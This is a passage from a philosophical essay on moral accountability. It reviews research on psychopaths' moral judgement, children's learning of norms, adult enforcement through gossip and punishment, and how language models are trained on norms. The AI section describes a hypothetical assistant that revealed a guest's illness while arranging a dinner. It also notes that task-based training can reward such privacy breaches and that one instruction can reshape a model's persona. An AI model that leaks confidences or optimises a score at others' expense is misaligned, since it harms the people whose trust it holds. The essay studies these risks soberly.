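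The psychologist James Blair reported the most influential evidence in 1995. He gave a version of Turiel's test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all of normal intelligence and all charged with murder or manslaughter. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that the psychopaths were psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of Psychopathic Disorder. They treated moral and conventional misdeeds alike, while the other offenders distinguished between them much as ordinary adults do.

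Blair had predicted that psychopaths would regard all rules as conventions and say that hitting was fine if the authorities allowed it. Instead they tended to say that everything was wrong, whatever the authorities said. Blair suggested that they were trying to appear reformed to improve their chances of release. That is plausible, but it means he had to explain away their answers to keep his theory. Levy (2013) remarks in *Psychopaths and blame* that the answers, taken at face value, might show that psychopaths think all norms are moral.

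For *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl recruited 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. They told the participants that half the misdeeds on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asked which ones, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning them all. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

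The larger sample is one reason to trust the later result, but the two studies may also have measured different things. Levy argues that Blair asked prisoners what they thought, whereas Aharoni and his colleagues in effect asked them to predict what normal people would think. An anthropologist can predict her hosts' moral verdicts without sharing any of them. The later task was also easier, because the participants knew how many items belonged in each category. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, as one would expect if they were working out other people's habits of speech. Prisoners' total scores on the checklist made no difference to how they did on the task, but those with worse scores on its emotional part did worse. Levy thinks that these prisoners relied on their own poor judgement when they could not infer the answer.

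This explains the conflict well, but it is an interpretation made after the fact. Testing it would require asking the same people both questions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that came close, which asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their personal standards and in their grasp of society's, though most online workers are very different from the killers Blair studied.

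Some evidence suggests that psychopaths have trouble with particular reasons rather than with rules in general. Levy cites studies in which they scored low on judgements about harm and fairness but normally or nearly normally on judgements about authority, loyalty and purity. Other evidence points towards motivation. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered a series of dilemmas and said whether an act that would bring about a better result was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to act, but no more likely to call the act acceptable. Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used Turiel's test and five other tools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they concluded that if psychopaths have any deficits in moral judgement, these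 "seem subtle". Most psychopaths can probably learn what other people condemn, but whether they see for themselves why it deserves condemning is much less certain.

### Should we excuse someone who cannot see the point?

Levy had already argued in 2007 that we should excuse psychopaths. On his reading of Blair, a psychopath thinks that hurting someone is wrong only in the way that double-parking is, so he never knowingly does anything very bad. Manuel Vargas and Nichols replied that we blame people for breaking conventions too, and asked why that was not enough to blame psychopaths. Levy answered that conventions get their seriousness mostly from morality. Jumping a queue is worse than wearing the wrong tie because other people have relied on the queue and will suffer for it. Someone who can't see why their suffering matters will think the two are equally minor.

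By 2013 Levy was also arguing that we should excuse psychopaths even if they count as having moral knowledge. He says blame should depend on the moral content of an action, which comes from what the agent intends and from the facts she takes to be relevant. Someone who sees a moral reason and ignores it does something worse than someone who never registers it. A psychopath who grows up in a slave society and doesn't bother to help catch a runaway has broken the local code, but surely we don't blame him, since he has not disregarded any genuine moral reason. The situation looks the same to him when he breaks a rule against assault in a better society, so Levy argues that we should excuse him there too.

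I don't think the comparison works as stated. A simpler explanation of why we don't blame the man who leaves the runaway alone is that he has done nothing wrong. No one has a legitimate complaint against him for that, whatever he understands, but the man he assaults does. The two cases may feel alike to the psychopath, but we would need further argument to show that blame should depend on how they feel to him.

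Levy also argues that some psychopaths don't understand what a person is. Having a life of one's own partly means carrying out plans over years, which requires imagining oneself in the future and remembering oneself in the past. Many psychopaths seem to be bad at this. One prisoner told interviewers that he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Another said that a man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". Levy infers that such people can intend to hurt someone but not to wreck a life, because they don't properly understand what a life is. He concedes that the argument may not cover more successful psychopaths, who can follow a plan. It also seems weak for swindlers, who often have to understand exactly what their victims are saving for in order to get the money.

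Gary Watson reached a similar conclusion in "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011). He allowed that a psychopath's cruelty is really his own, so we can call him vicious. But holding someone accountable means making a demand on him as a person who could recognise one's claim to better treatment, and Watson thought that psychopaths cannot recognise such claims. On this view, a psychopath's acts are attributable to him, but he is not accountable for them.

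T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert deny that understanding makes this difference. A psychopath who breaks someone's arm knows that it hurts and that the victim objects, and he goes ahead because he doesn't think her objection matters. For Scanlon, that judgement is enough for blame, even if the psychopath could never have reached a better one. Scanlon also has an answer to Wallace's worry about fairness. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he argued that blaming someone mainly means changing one's attitudes towards him because of what his conduct means for one's relationship with him. If Ruth's brother had never been able to see why secrets matter, Tom would still be justified in not trusting him, and nobody would owe the brother a fair chance to avoid that distrust.

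Shoemaker tried to show that something is missing from such a view by imagining aliens who think it wrong to walk on grass because of what this does to the grass. We can learn their rule and predict their anger, but we can't see the bending of a blade of grass as a reason for anything. Even if the aliens are right and we disregard something important every time we cross a lawn, it seems misguided of them to resent us for it. A psychopath may be in the same position toward other people. Levy quotes a rapist who had noticed that his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it, because "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

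A defender of Scanlon can reply that the cases are not really parallel. Grass doesn't object to anything, whereas a psychopath's victims tell him to stop. He understands them well enough to threaten them, and he knows what it is to want something not to happen to him. Talbert adds that blame can be a protest in which the victim rejects what the wrongdoer's act implies about her. She can have good reason to protest even if he can never see her point, just as political prisoners protest against governments that will not listen.

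I think Talbert is right that such a protest can be justified, and that nobody should ask a victim to stay calm because her attacker's sense of morality is defective. But a protest can be worth making for the sake of the person who makes it or those who overhear it, so a justified protest doesn't show that the attacker is accountable. He can't answer to the victim's demand unless he is able to understand it. If Scanlon and Talbert are nevertheless right about blame, the first premise is too strict about who can be blamed, though normative competence could still be enough for accountability.

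### Four grades of understanding

All these people know something about the code, so it is unhelpful to ask simply whether someone "understands morality". We can distinguish four grades of understanding, using the rule that Ruth's brother broke:

1. *Knowing what is forbidden.* He can say that you mustn't repeat what a friend tells you in confidence.
2. *Applying it to new cases.* He realises that asking the cook for plain food "because of Tom's treatment" also gives the secret away, although nobody ever taught him that example.
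3. *Seeing why it is forbidden.* He recognises that it is for Tom to decide who knows about his illness, and takes this to count against telling people even when nobody would find out.
4. *Being moved by that reason.* He keeps quiet for Tom's sake.

English courts since *Windle* have required only the first grade of understanding, and only of the law. The prisoners in the study by Aharoni and his colleagues showed the first grade and perhaps some of the second, since they could sort misdeeds as other people would. Levy's anthropologist may have mastered both. She can even recite her hosts' reasons for a rule, but she reaches the third grade only if she thinks those reasons count. JoJo can apply his father's code to any new victim without seeing the strongest reason against what he does.

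The grades don't always come in order. A toddler who offers her blanket to a crying child is moved by the other child's distress long before she could state a rule about it. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can have the third grade entirely without the fourth. Internalists hold that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be moved at least a little to avoid it. Psychopaths, who can condemn an act in the usual words and do it without remorse, look like counterexamples. Some internalists have used Blair's study to argue that psychopaths don't really mean what they say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victor Kumar takes the middle view that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments".

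Accountability can't require someone to reach the fourth grade every time, because then nobody could be blamed for doing what he knew was wrong. Ruth's brother understood why he should keep quiet, but he told the guests anyway because he liked the attention. Tom can hold him accountable because the brother can care about such a reason and has done so on other occasions.

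## How people learn a moral code and hold one another to it

Tom can blame Ruth's brother for telling the guests, but not her four-year-old son. The difference comes largely from the decades the brother has spent among other people. The second premise of the argument for machine accountability is that people acquire, through social learning and enforcement, the ability to grasp a moral code and answer to its demands. Psychologists have studied this learning mostly in young children, while economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied how adults enforce the rules on one another.

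### From copying to protesting

Children start copying adults before they understand norms. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, cite evidence that infants imitate simple actions with objects from about nine to twelve months. By eighteen months they copy what an adult does on purpose rather than by accident. But a child who copies her mother by whispering near a sleeping baby may think only that this is what people do, without thinking that someone who shouts has done anything wrong.

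Adults often tell children what the rules are. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) describes the psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards's analysis of records of everyday misdeeds by children in a Luo-speaking community in southern Kenya and toddlers in a classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York. The children frequently received explicit instruction, along with commands and threats. Adults also teach unintentionally when they "leak" their attitudes in casual remarks about what other people have done, according to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023). For example, a girl who hears her father say of a neighbour, "I'll never tell him anything again", can learn that people are expected to keep secrets.

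Children can infer a rule from very little. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* cites evidence that three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object "correctly" only once will protest when someone uses it differently. Children can also mistake a common habit for a rule. In research that Heyes reviews, children aged four to thirteen heard that a group commonly listened to one kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some explained that it wasn't allowed. Adults tend to make a similar mistake by treating common behaviour as justifiable. Inferring rules this readily helps people learn fast, but it also means that a child can pick up a bad rule just from seeing people behave badly.

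A child who protests shows more than one who copies, because she applies the rule to someone else. Rakoczy and colleagues tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds with invented games. In one, called "daxing", an experimenter used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the experimenter showed both actions as equally good and called neither of them daxing. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, and then tipped the board the same way.

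The three-year-olds often corrected Max when he made a mistake in the game, but rarely when he did the same thing outside it. Many used the language of rules ("It does not go like this!"). The two-year-olds also objected more to the mistake, but mostly by giving orders.

In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds learned the daxing game, this time with building blocks. Max always built with the blocks, after announcing either that he would dax or that he would rather build. The children protested much more when he had said he would dax. They apparently understood that the rule applied to Max only if he had joined the game. Two-year-olds showed the same difference in a simpler version, though again without mentioning rules.

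*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that such studies provide limited evidence about social norms, because the rules of a game define the game. Someone who tips the board isn't daxing, but someone who breaks a confidence is still having a conversation. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also note that this research examines norms outside any moral context. So a protesting three-year-old has the idea that there is a right way to do something. She needs that idea for morality, but she can have it without knowing why Tom would mind.

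Children also begin to apply rules to themselves when nobody is scolding them. Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello (2016) arranged small accidents for just over sixty children aged two and a similar number aged three. The children caused some of the accidents and an adult caused the others, and only some harmed anyone. Two-year-olds tried harder to put things right when someone had been harmed, whoever was to blame. Three-year-olds tried hardest when they had caused the harm, which suggests guilt as well as sympathy. This is compatible with Nichols's point that children don't understand guilt until about seven, since a child can feel guilt years before she can explain it.

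### Children who pay to punish

Children give up nothing when they correct a puppet. Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken tested whether children would make a sacrifice to enforce a rule. In *Costly third-party punishment in young children* (2015), they asked five- and six-year-olds to accept or reject ways of dividing resources between two absent children. Six-year-olds rejected unfair divisions more often than fair ones, but five-year-olds did not. The children punished less when they had to give something up to do it, though they were still willing to make some sacrifice. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, five-year-olds will already reject an unfair offer to themselves, even if they end up with nothing. Children therefore seem to resent unfairness to themselves before they will make a sacrifice to oppose unfairness to someone else.

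*Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 535 children aged five to fifteen in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. Each participant judged twelve divisions of six rewards made by an absent child, who had kept all six in half of the divisions and shared them equally in the other half. Participants could allow a division by putting one of their own sweets in a green box, or cancel it by putting one in a red box. In the costly condition they lost any sweets they put in the red box, while in the free condition they got them all back.

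Children in all six countries cancelled selfish divisions more often than equal ones. In Canada, India, Peru and the United States, older children punished selfishness more than younger ones did. Canadian and American children punished more overall when they didn't have to give anything up to do it, whereas Ugandan children punished selfishness more when they did.

The design leaves some doubt about the children's motives. Cancelling a selfish division took rewards only from the selfish child, but cancelling an equal one also took three from a child who had done nothing. A child who merely disliked hurting the innocent would cancel fewer equal divisions. That dislike can't explain why a child would give something up to cancel a selfish division, since nobody gained by it.

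Younger children seem to care more about the victim than the culprit. Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Restorative Justice in Children*, found that three-year-olds intervened for victims as much as for themselves and preferred to return a displaced object to its owner. Children may learn whom to punish partly from others. In a study by Salali et al. (2015), 245 children aged three to eight watched someone give something up to punish. The children copied that person whether the offer was unequal or equal, and older children copied more.

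Children don't absorb every lesson equally well, however. In research that McAuliffe and colleagues describe, Bailey House and others told some children that it was good to punish selfishness and others that it was good to punish equal sharing. Both messages influenced the children, but they were more likely to follow the first. Perhaps they were born with some preference for equal shares, or perhaps they had already learned it from their parents.

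### A mechanism for acquiring norms

Sripada and Stich propose that people learn and enforce norms through two innate mechanisms. The *acquisition mechanism* detects signs that people nearby have a norm, infers what it requires and passes this information to the *implementation mechanism*. Acquisition starts early in life and can't be turned off at will, though it may gradually shut down after adolescence. The implementation mechanism stores the norm, detects violations and motivates people both to comply with the norm for its own sake and to punish those who don't.

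Suppose a boy watches his mother refuse to tell a curious visitor what the doctor said to her sister. In Sripada and Stich's model, his acquisition mechanism detects that she was guarding something and infers a rule about other people's health. From then on he feels some pressure to keep quiet about such things and some anger at anyone who doesn't, though nobody has taught him to be angry. Sripada and Stich think this untaught anger strongly supports their model, because adults teach children that hitting babies is wrong but seldom have to tell them to be angry with people who do it.

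The model has to explain why moral norms differ so much between societies. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid insults and slander as well as hitting, while the Yanomamö of South America permit violence in a quarrel and admire displays of fighting spirit. Almost every child learns the local norms quite early. Richard Shweder and his colleagues compared Hyde Park in Illinois with Bhubaneswar in India and found that most of the differences between the two communities' moral norms were already present in seven-year-olds.

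Sripada and Stich don't know exactly what triggers the acquisition mechanism. Seeing offenders punished can't be the only cue, because children learn some rules that they have never seen anyone break. How people store a norm is also uncertain. They might store it as a sentence, or they might store examples, such as stealing from the church plate and keeping a promise to a dying man, and judge a new case by how closely it resembles them. Storing examples would explain why parents and priests teach with stories.

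A store of examples would help someone apply a rule to new cases, and the motive to comply with the rule for its own sake resembles being moved by a moral reason. But someone could have both without seeing why the rule is worth having. Heyes says that Sripada and Stich treat explicit reasoning as part of a "semidetached" system. If accountability requires seeing why a rule is worth having, the two mechanisms can't explain it on their own.

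### Is some moral knowledge innate or reasoned out?

On the model, children inherit the capacity to learn norms, but they may or may not inherit any norms. Some psychologists think that infants judge conduct before anyone could have taught them to. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (2022), Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues showed eight-month-olds figures on a screen, where a stone crushed any figure that the infant looked at steadily. From five experiments with 120 infants, they concluded that the infants used their gaze to punish figures that had behaved antisocially. But looking is difficult to interpret, and a famous related result has failed to replicate. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment in a joint study published in 2024, 49%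 of the infants chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

Heyes doubts that people have mental abilities specific to learning norms. A skill can be important in many societies and learned early without a special evolved mechanism, as reading is, because people haven't been reading long enough to evolve one. Finding that others share one's judgement activates the same reward system in the brain as food or money does. Heyes proposes that children learn norms with abilities they also use for other things. They then use ordinary reasoning and their understanding of other minds to develop a more explicit way of thinking about rules, which they learn by talking and playing with people who already think that way.

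Children may also reason about the evidence they get. Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have used Bayesian models, which calculate how far evidence should shift someone's confidence in a hypothesis, to explain why people tend to interpret rules as forbidding *acts* rather than *results*. For example, suppose a girl is working out whether her parents have a narrow rule against telling secrets or a broad one against letting them get out. The broad rule would also cover leaving a letter where a visitor could see it. Imagine ten equally common ways of telling a secret and ten equally common ways of letting one slip. If the broad rule were in force and her parents scolded every breach, each scolding would have a one in two chance of being about telling. If the narrow rule were in force, all of them would be. After five scoldings, all about telling, she can compare the rules:

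P(five about telling | narrow rule) / P(five about telling | broad rule) = 1 / (1/2)⁵ = 32

The evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1, so she didn't need to be born with the distinction between doing something and letting it happen, or to be taught it by her parents.

Many philosophers have thought that reason can do much more than this. Kant held that any rational person could work out her basic duties by reflection, whatever her neighbours believed. Reformers seem to support him, since someone who criticises her community's code can't simply have absorbed the criticism from it. Turiel thought that even children could partly see for themselves that hitting is wrong, because it hurts. If "social learning" means adopting other people's opinions, these are exceptions to the second premise. But the child learned that hitting hurts from someone who cried, and most reformers take principles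 that others taught them and apply them where others hadn't.

The premise is therefore roughly right about the content of a code. Ruth could not work out by reflection alone that her friends expect silence about an illness but not about a promotion. The premise is less well supported on what a learner must start with. If Sripada and Stich are right, a machine would need a substitute for the mechanisms that evolved to handle norms, including the motive to comply, whereas on Heyes's account general-purpose learning and a lot of conversation might be enough.

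### How people enforce a code without courts

People keep enforcing the code as adults. When Ruth's brother tells the guests about Tom's illness, Tom rebukes him. The guests talk about it afterwards, and some stop confiding in Ruth's brother. If he apologises and is discreet for a year or so, they may confide in him again. According to Sripada and Stich, people in every known society use gossip and ostracism in this way.

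Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz (2014) studied gossip and exclusion in an experiment with 216 people. Participants played a game about contributing to a common fund, in groups that kept changing. In some versions, players could send a note about a former partner to that person's next group, whose members could then vote to exclude someone. Groups excluded selfish players, and when those players were allowed back, they contributed about as much as people who had never been excluded.

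An apology helps others decide whether to take someone back. The sociologist Erving Goffman suggested in *Relations in Public* (1971) that a person who apologises splits herself into a guilty part and a part that sides with the offended person and agrees that the rule was a good one. On this view, "I'm sorry you were upset" is irritating because the speaker regrets the consequences without taking the victim's side against what she did.

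Blame can be costly for the person who does the blaming, so economists have wondered why anyone bothers. Sripada and Stich describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in which 240 people played in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four. If a player invests *c* and the whole group invests *C*, she ends up with:

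20 − *c* + 0.4*C*

Each unit a player invests costs her a net 0.6 but earns the group as a whole a net 0.6. Each player gets 32 if everyone invests everything and 20 if nobody invests anything. A free-rider who keeps her money while the others invest all of theirs gets 44, and the others get 24 each.

In one version, players could pay one unit to take three from another group member after seeing what everyone had invested. The groups changed after each of the six rounds and the players were anonymous, so nobody could benefit from having punished a free-rider. Even so, 84.3% of players punished at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more. Investment rose over the six rounds when players could punish and fell when they couldn't.

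Heyes warns that players in such games may want to impress the experimenter, who is always watching. In more natural settings, Western bystanders rarely give something up to punish someone when they think nobody can see them. People in small-scale societies seldom do so unless the offender has seriously harmed them or their families. The motive to punish is probably real, but laboratory games exaggerate how often people act on it.

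Punishment doesn't always support cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities, but kept each group together for ten rounds with punishment. In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished people who had contributed less than themselves. In Athens and Muscat, they also spent a good deal punishing people who had contributed as much as themselves or more. Average contributions with punishment ranged from about 18 out of 20 in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Students punished generous players more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. The researchers thought some of this was revenge by free-riders who had been punished earlier. One group of students can hardly represent a country, but the differences were large. As Leibo and colleagues note,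 the pressure that sustains a good norm can also stabilise bad behaviour.

### Ranchers and villagers

People who live near each other have easier ways to enforce a norm than paying to hurt strangers. The lawyer Robert Ellickson studied how neighbours did this in Shasta County, California, for *Order Without Law* (1991). Cattle there often strayed onto other people's land. In areas legally classed as "open range", a rancher generally wasn't liable for damage his cattle did to an unfenced field, but in "closed range" he was. Ellickson expected this difference to affect how neighbours settled their disputes.

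The law hardly mattered. Many ranchers had mistaken ideas about it, and nearly everybody in both areas followed the same norm, that an owner should look after his animals. A landowner who found a stray cow would ring the owner, who was supposed to apologise and fetch it. Neighbours kept rough mental accounts of favours and nuisances, and someone who was owed for a trampled garden might get help with a fence instead of money. If the owner did nothing, his neighbours would gossip about him, then perhaps threaten to drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient. Ranchers thought suing a neighbour was itself bad behaviour.

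The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar escalation in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compares communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water. She identified eight features of the communities that had managed their resources successfully for a long time. The fifth was graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and increase depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. In some Japanese villages, guards patrolled the common land and could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught gathering plants out of season. For worse offences, the village could cut off contact with a household or eventually banish it.

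Ostrom thought a small fine worked by reminding an offender of the rule and showing everyone else that people who broke it got caught, even though it couldn't outweigh the profit from a determined theft. Most villagers were willing to comply as long as others did, so a reminder was usually enough. Starting with small fines also left room for mistakes and emergencies. When some villagers cut poles before the official date because their vegetables needed them sooner, they settled the matter with a donation to the village school.

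### What fines can damage and what law can add

A fine doesn't always work as a reminder. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when some were late, a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, then less than three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine about twelve weeks later. Lateness did not rise like this at the four centres without a fine.

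Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, but that after the fine they saw it as a service with a price, even when that price dropped to zero. They also offered a second explanation, in which no norm was displaced. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and they learned from the fine that it was nothing worse than paying ten shekels. Both explanations fit the results, so the study shows only that a legal-style penalty *can* replace a moral reason, not that it did. The comparison with Ostrom's villages favours the first explanation a little. Fines there were also small, but a villager who paid one faced neighbours who thought he had behaved badly.

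Law can help when people disagree about what counts as a wrong. In *What Is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast model a seller who deals with two buyers. The buyers can discipline him only by boycotting him together, because a buyer who boycotts alone loses a supplier and does him little harm. But each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating, so neither can be confident that the other will join her. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the buyers need a common authority that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable. If each buyer expects the other to follow its classification, they can boycott the seller whenever it rules that he has cheated, and the authority doesn't need its own police.

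The courts of medieval Iceland worked roughly this way. In the model, the authority's rules also have to be public, clear and fairly stable so that buyers can use them to predict what other buyers will do. The ranchers of Shasta County didn't need such an authority because they already agreed on who should fetch a stray cow, but they would have needed one if half of them had thought the landowner should do it.

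### What enforcement requires of the person

Blame, gossip, exclusion and fines all assume certain things about the person they are aimed at. Even Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, who thinks that blame mainly conditions behaviour, holds that people have to be sensitive to approval and disapproval for it to work on them. The practices in this section assume four things:

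- *A lasting identity.* The man whom the neighbours warn each other about has to be the one who turns up next week. Fehr and Gächter's players never met the same free-rider again, but punishing her could help others because she took the lesson with her to the next group.
- *Memory.* A rancher who had forgotten the trampled garden wouldn't know why his neighbour was being cold to him. Penalties can increase with repeated offences only if someone has kept track of the earlier ones, and they are useful as warnings only if the offender remembers them.
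- *Concern for standing.* Gossip had little effect on one large cattleman in Shasta County, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, and his neighbours eventually turned to county politics to restrain him. A person who doesn't care what others think can still obey them, but they will have to use force or money.
- *Something to lose.* Fehr and Gächter's players could lose units of money, and a Japanese household could lose its place in the village. Ruth's brother can lose the trust of his friends, which matters to him only because he wants to go on having friends.

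## How machines are taught human norms, and how well they follow them

Whatever Ruth's assistant had learned about secrets before it wrote to her guests came from text, the ratings of paid strangers and exercises set by its developers. Nobody has ever confided in it as a friend, or stopped confiding in it as a punishment. The third premise of the argument for machine accountability is that a machine could acquire the ability that people acquire by growing up among others. Researchers can test part of that premise by examining what today's training teaches a model about a moral code and how reliably the model applies it.

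### From predicting text to practising tasks

Developers begin by training a model to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a passage. A program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the one that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions the model has learned a lot about conduct, because it can't predict advice columns, novels and court reports well without learning what people condemn and how they excuse themselves.

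Leibo and colleagues illustrate how much this achieves with a problem from 2016, when AI safety researchers were worrying about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. A language model doesn't need this specified, because it has already learned that phones usually belong to somebody. But it has learned just as well how people gossip. Given the first half of a malicious letter, a model at this stage will probably write the second half in the same spirit.

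The later stages of training make some of these ways of talking much more likely than others. Usually people first write sample answers for the model to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which one a rater will choose. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and a standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

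P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose invitation A says only that dinner will be early and simple, and scores 2. Invitation B adds that the reason is Tom's chemotherapy, and scores 0.5. The scores differ by 1.5, so the reward model predicts that 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%, of raters would choose A. If more than 82% choose A, further training widens the gap between the scores, and if fewer do, it narrows the gap. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

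The score depends on which answer raters chose, whatever their reasons. A rater who preferred A for Tom's sake has the same effect as one who preferred it because it was shorter. The ratings also may not express the raters' own morality. Leibo and colleagues compare raters to jurors, who apply rules that somebody else has given them. A company can give its raters a detailed rubric and ask them to answer on its behalf, so the model may learn to seek the company's approval.

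Developers can also train a model on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. A model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings. Leibo and colleagues point out that this process makes the norms implicit. The developers write the norms in plain English, but training turns them into changes in the model's weights, where nobody can read them.

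A system prompt, by contrast, is text that a company places at the start of every conversation, and a rule in it stops working as soon as somebody deletes it. Leibo and colleagues think explicit rules like these suit broad prohibitions, such as a ban on obscenity, better than details that depend on context. A rule against ever mentioning anybody's health would have protected Tom, but it would also stop the assistant from telling a paramedic about Ruth's allergy.

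Agents also train by practising whole tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the results, and the developers adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. An assistant that practised organising parties might score well whenever all the guests replied and the caterer had the right menu. If the score did not include privacy, a message that revealed a guest's illness and got prompt replies would count as a success. This training can therefore weaken a norm that the model learned in earlier stages.

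### What agents learn from each other

Children practise norms among other people, and researchers have tried something similar with artificial agents. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Raphael Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that put simple learning programs without language into a simulated landscape with berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were so delayed that the agents had difficulty connecting them to eating it. In some versions this berry was taboo, which meant that eating it marked an agent and the others had an incentive to punish marked agents. The agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it.

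They did better still when the researchers made a harmless berry taboo as well. The extra rule gave the agents more practice at punishing offenders, so they learned to punish more reliably, and they learned to comply because punishment was reliable. This suggests one use for the arbitrary rules about dress and table manners that human communities enforce alongside the rule against hitting. The result is weaker evidence that machines could develop a moral code unaided. Köster and his colleagues built in the incentive to punish, much as Sripada and Stich suppose that evolution gave one to people, and an agent that avoids a berry because others punish those who eat it has not learned that the berry is poisonous.

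In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had pairs of language model agents each pick a name from a list. The agents gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record only of its own recent rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Even so, one name spread through the whole population. Some populations leaned towards a particular name even though individual agents had no preference for it. A minority that kept using another name could get the rest to switch to it.

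The agents repeated the winning name because of precedent, which makes it a convention as Leibo and colleagues define one. It is far from being a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The agents' interests never conflicted, because both gained from any match, and the experimenters handed out the points, so no agent had reason to blame another for picking the wrong name. The experiment still shows that language models can settle on shared practices that no developer chose. If thousands of assistants arranged parties with one another, they might start routinely exchanging guests' medical details.

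### Deciding by completing a pattern

Leibo and colleagues describe how all this learning could lead to a decision. They take three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? When an agent in their model observes something, it first fetches related items from its memory into a temporary working space. A language model uses those items to answer the first two questions, and the answers go into the working space too. Finally, the language model predicts what such a person would do, and the agent does it.

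In their example, a hungry woman called Alice, who likes apples, sees an apple and a banana on the table. She will most likely eat the apple. If her working space also contains the memory that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she becomes more likely to eat the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have the same effect, but it would also influence how she acts around apples on many other occasions. Tom's request to Ruth resembles Bob's, and the general rule about confidences resembles the ban on apples.

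The prediction can draw only on the weights and what reaches the working space. In the model, the agent retrieves the memory that most closely matches its query. A search for the guests' dietary needs would match Tom's sentence about chemotherapy much better than his sentence asking Ruth to tell nobody. An assistant built this way could have learned the rule about confidences and still have revealed his secret, because it didn't retrieve his request before predicting what to do.

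The second question, "what kind of person am I?", exposes a different weakness, because a developer or user can often change a model's answer with a single sentence. Leibo and colleagues call language models "pluripotent", since a short instruction can make one act like a righteous person or like a psychopath. Ruth, by contrast, can't make her brother discreet by telling him that he is.

Leibo and colleagues intend their account to cover people too, and if it did, the way machines learn and apply norms would be much less alien than it seems. But the researchers recommend the account as a useful way of talking and make no claim about how people "really are". They accept that rival theories, on which people pursue rewards, can fit the same facts, and they prefer their own because it is simpler. Since their theory could fit almost any behaviour, fitting the observed behaviour gives it little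 support, and the resemblance between people and language models remains a suggestion.

### Early attempts to teach morality directly

Before general assistants became common, some researchers tried to teach models morality as a separate subject. In 2020 Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published Social Chemistry 101, a collection of about 292,000 "rules of thumb" that paid workers wrote for everyday situations. A rule might be that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The people who post there are an unusual sample, and *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) says they bring confrontational, justice-seeking norms with them.

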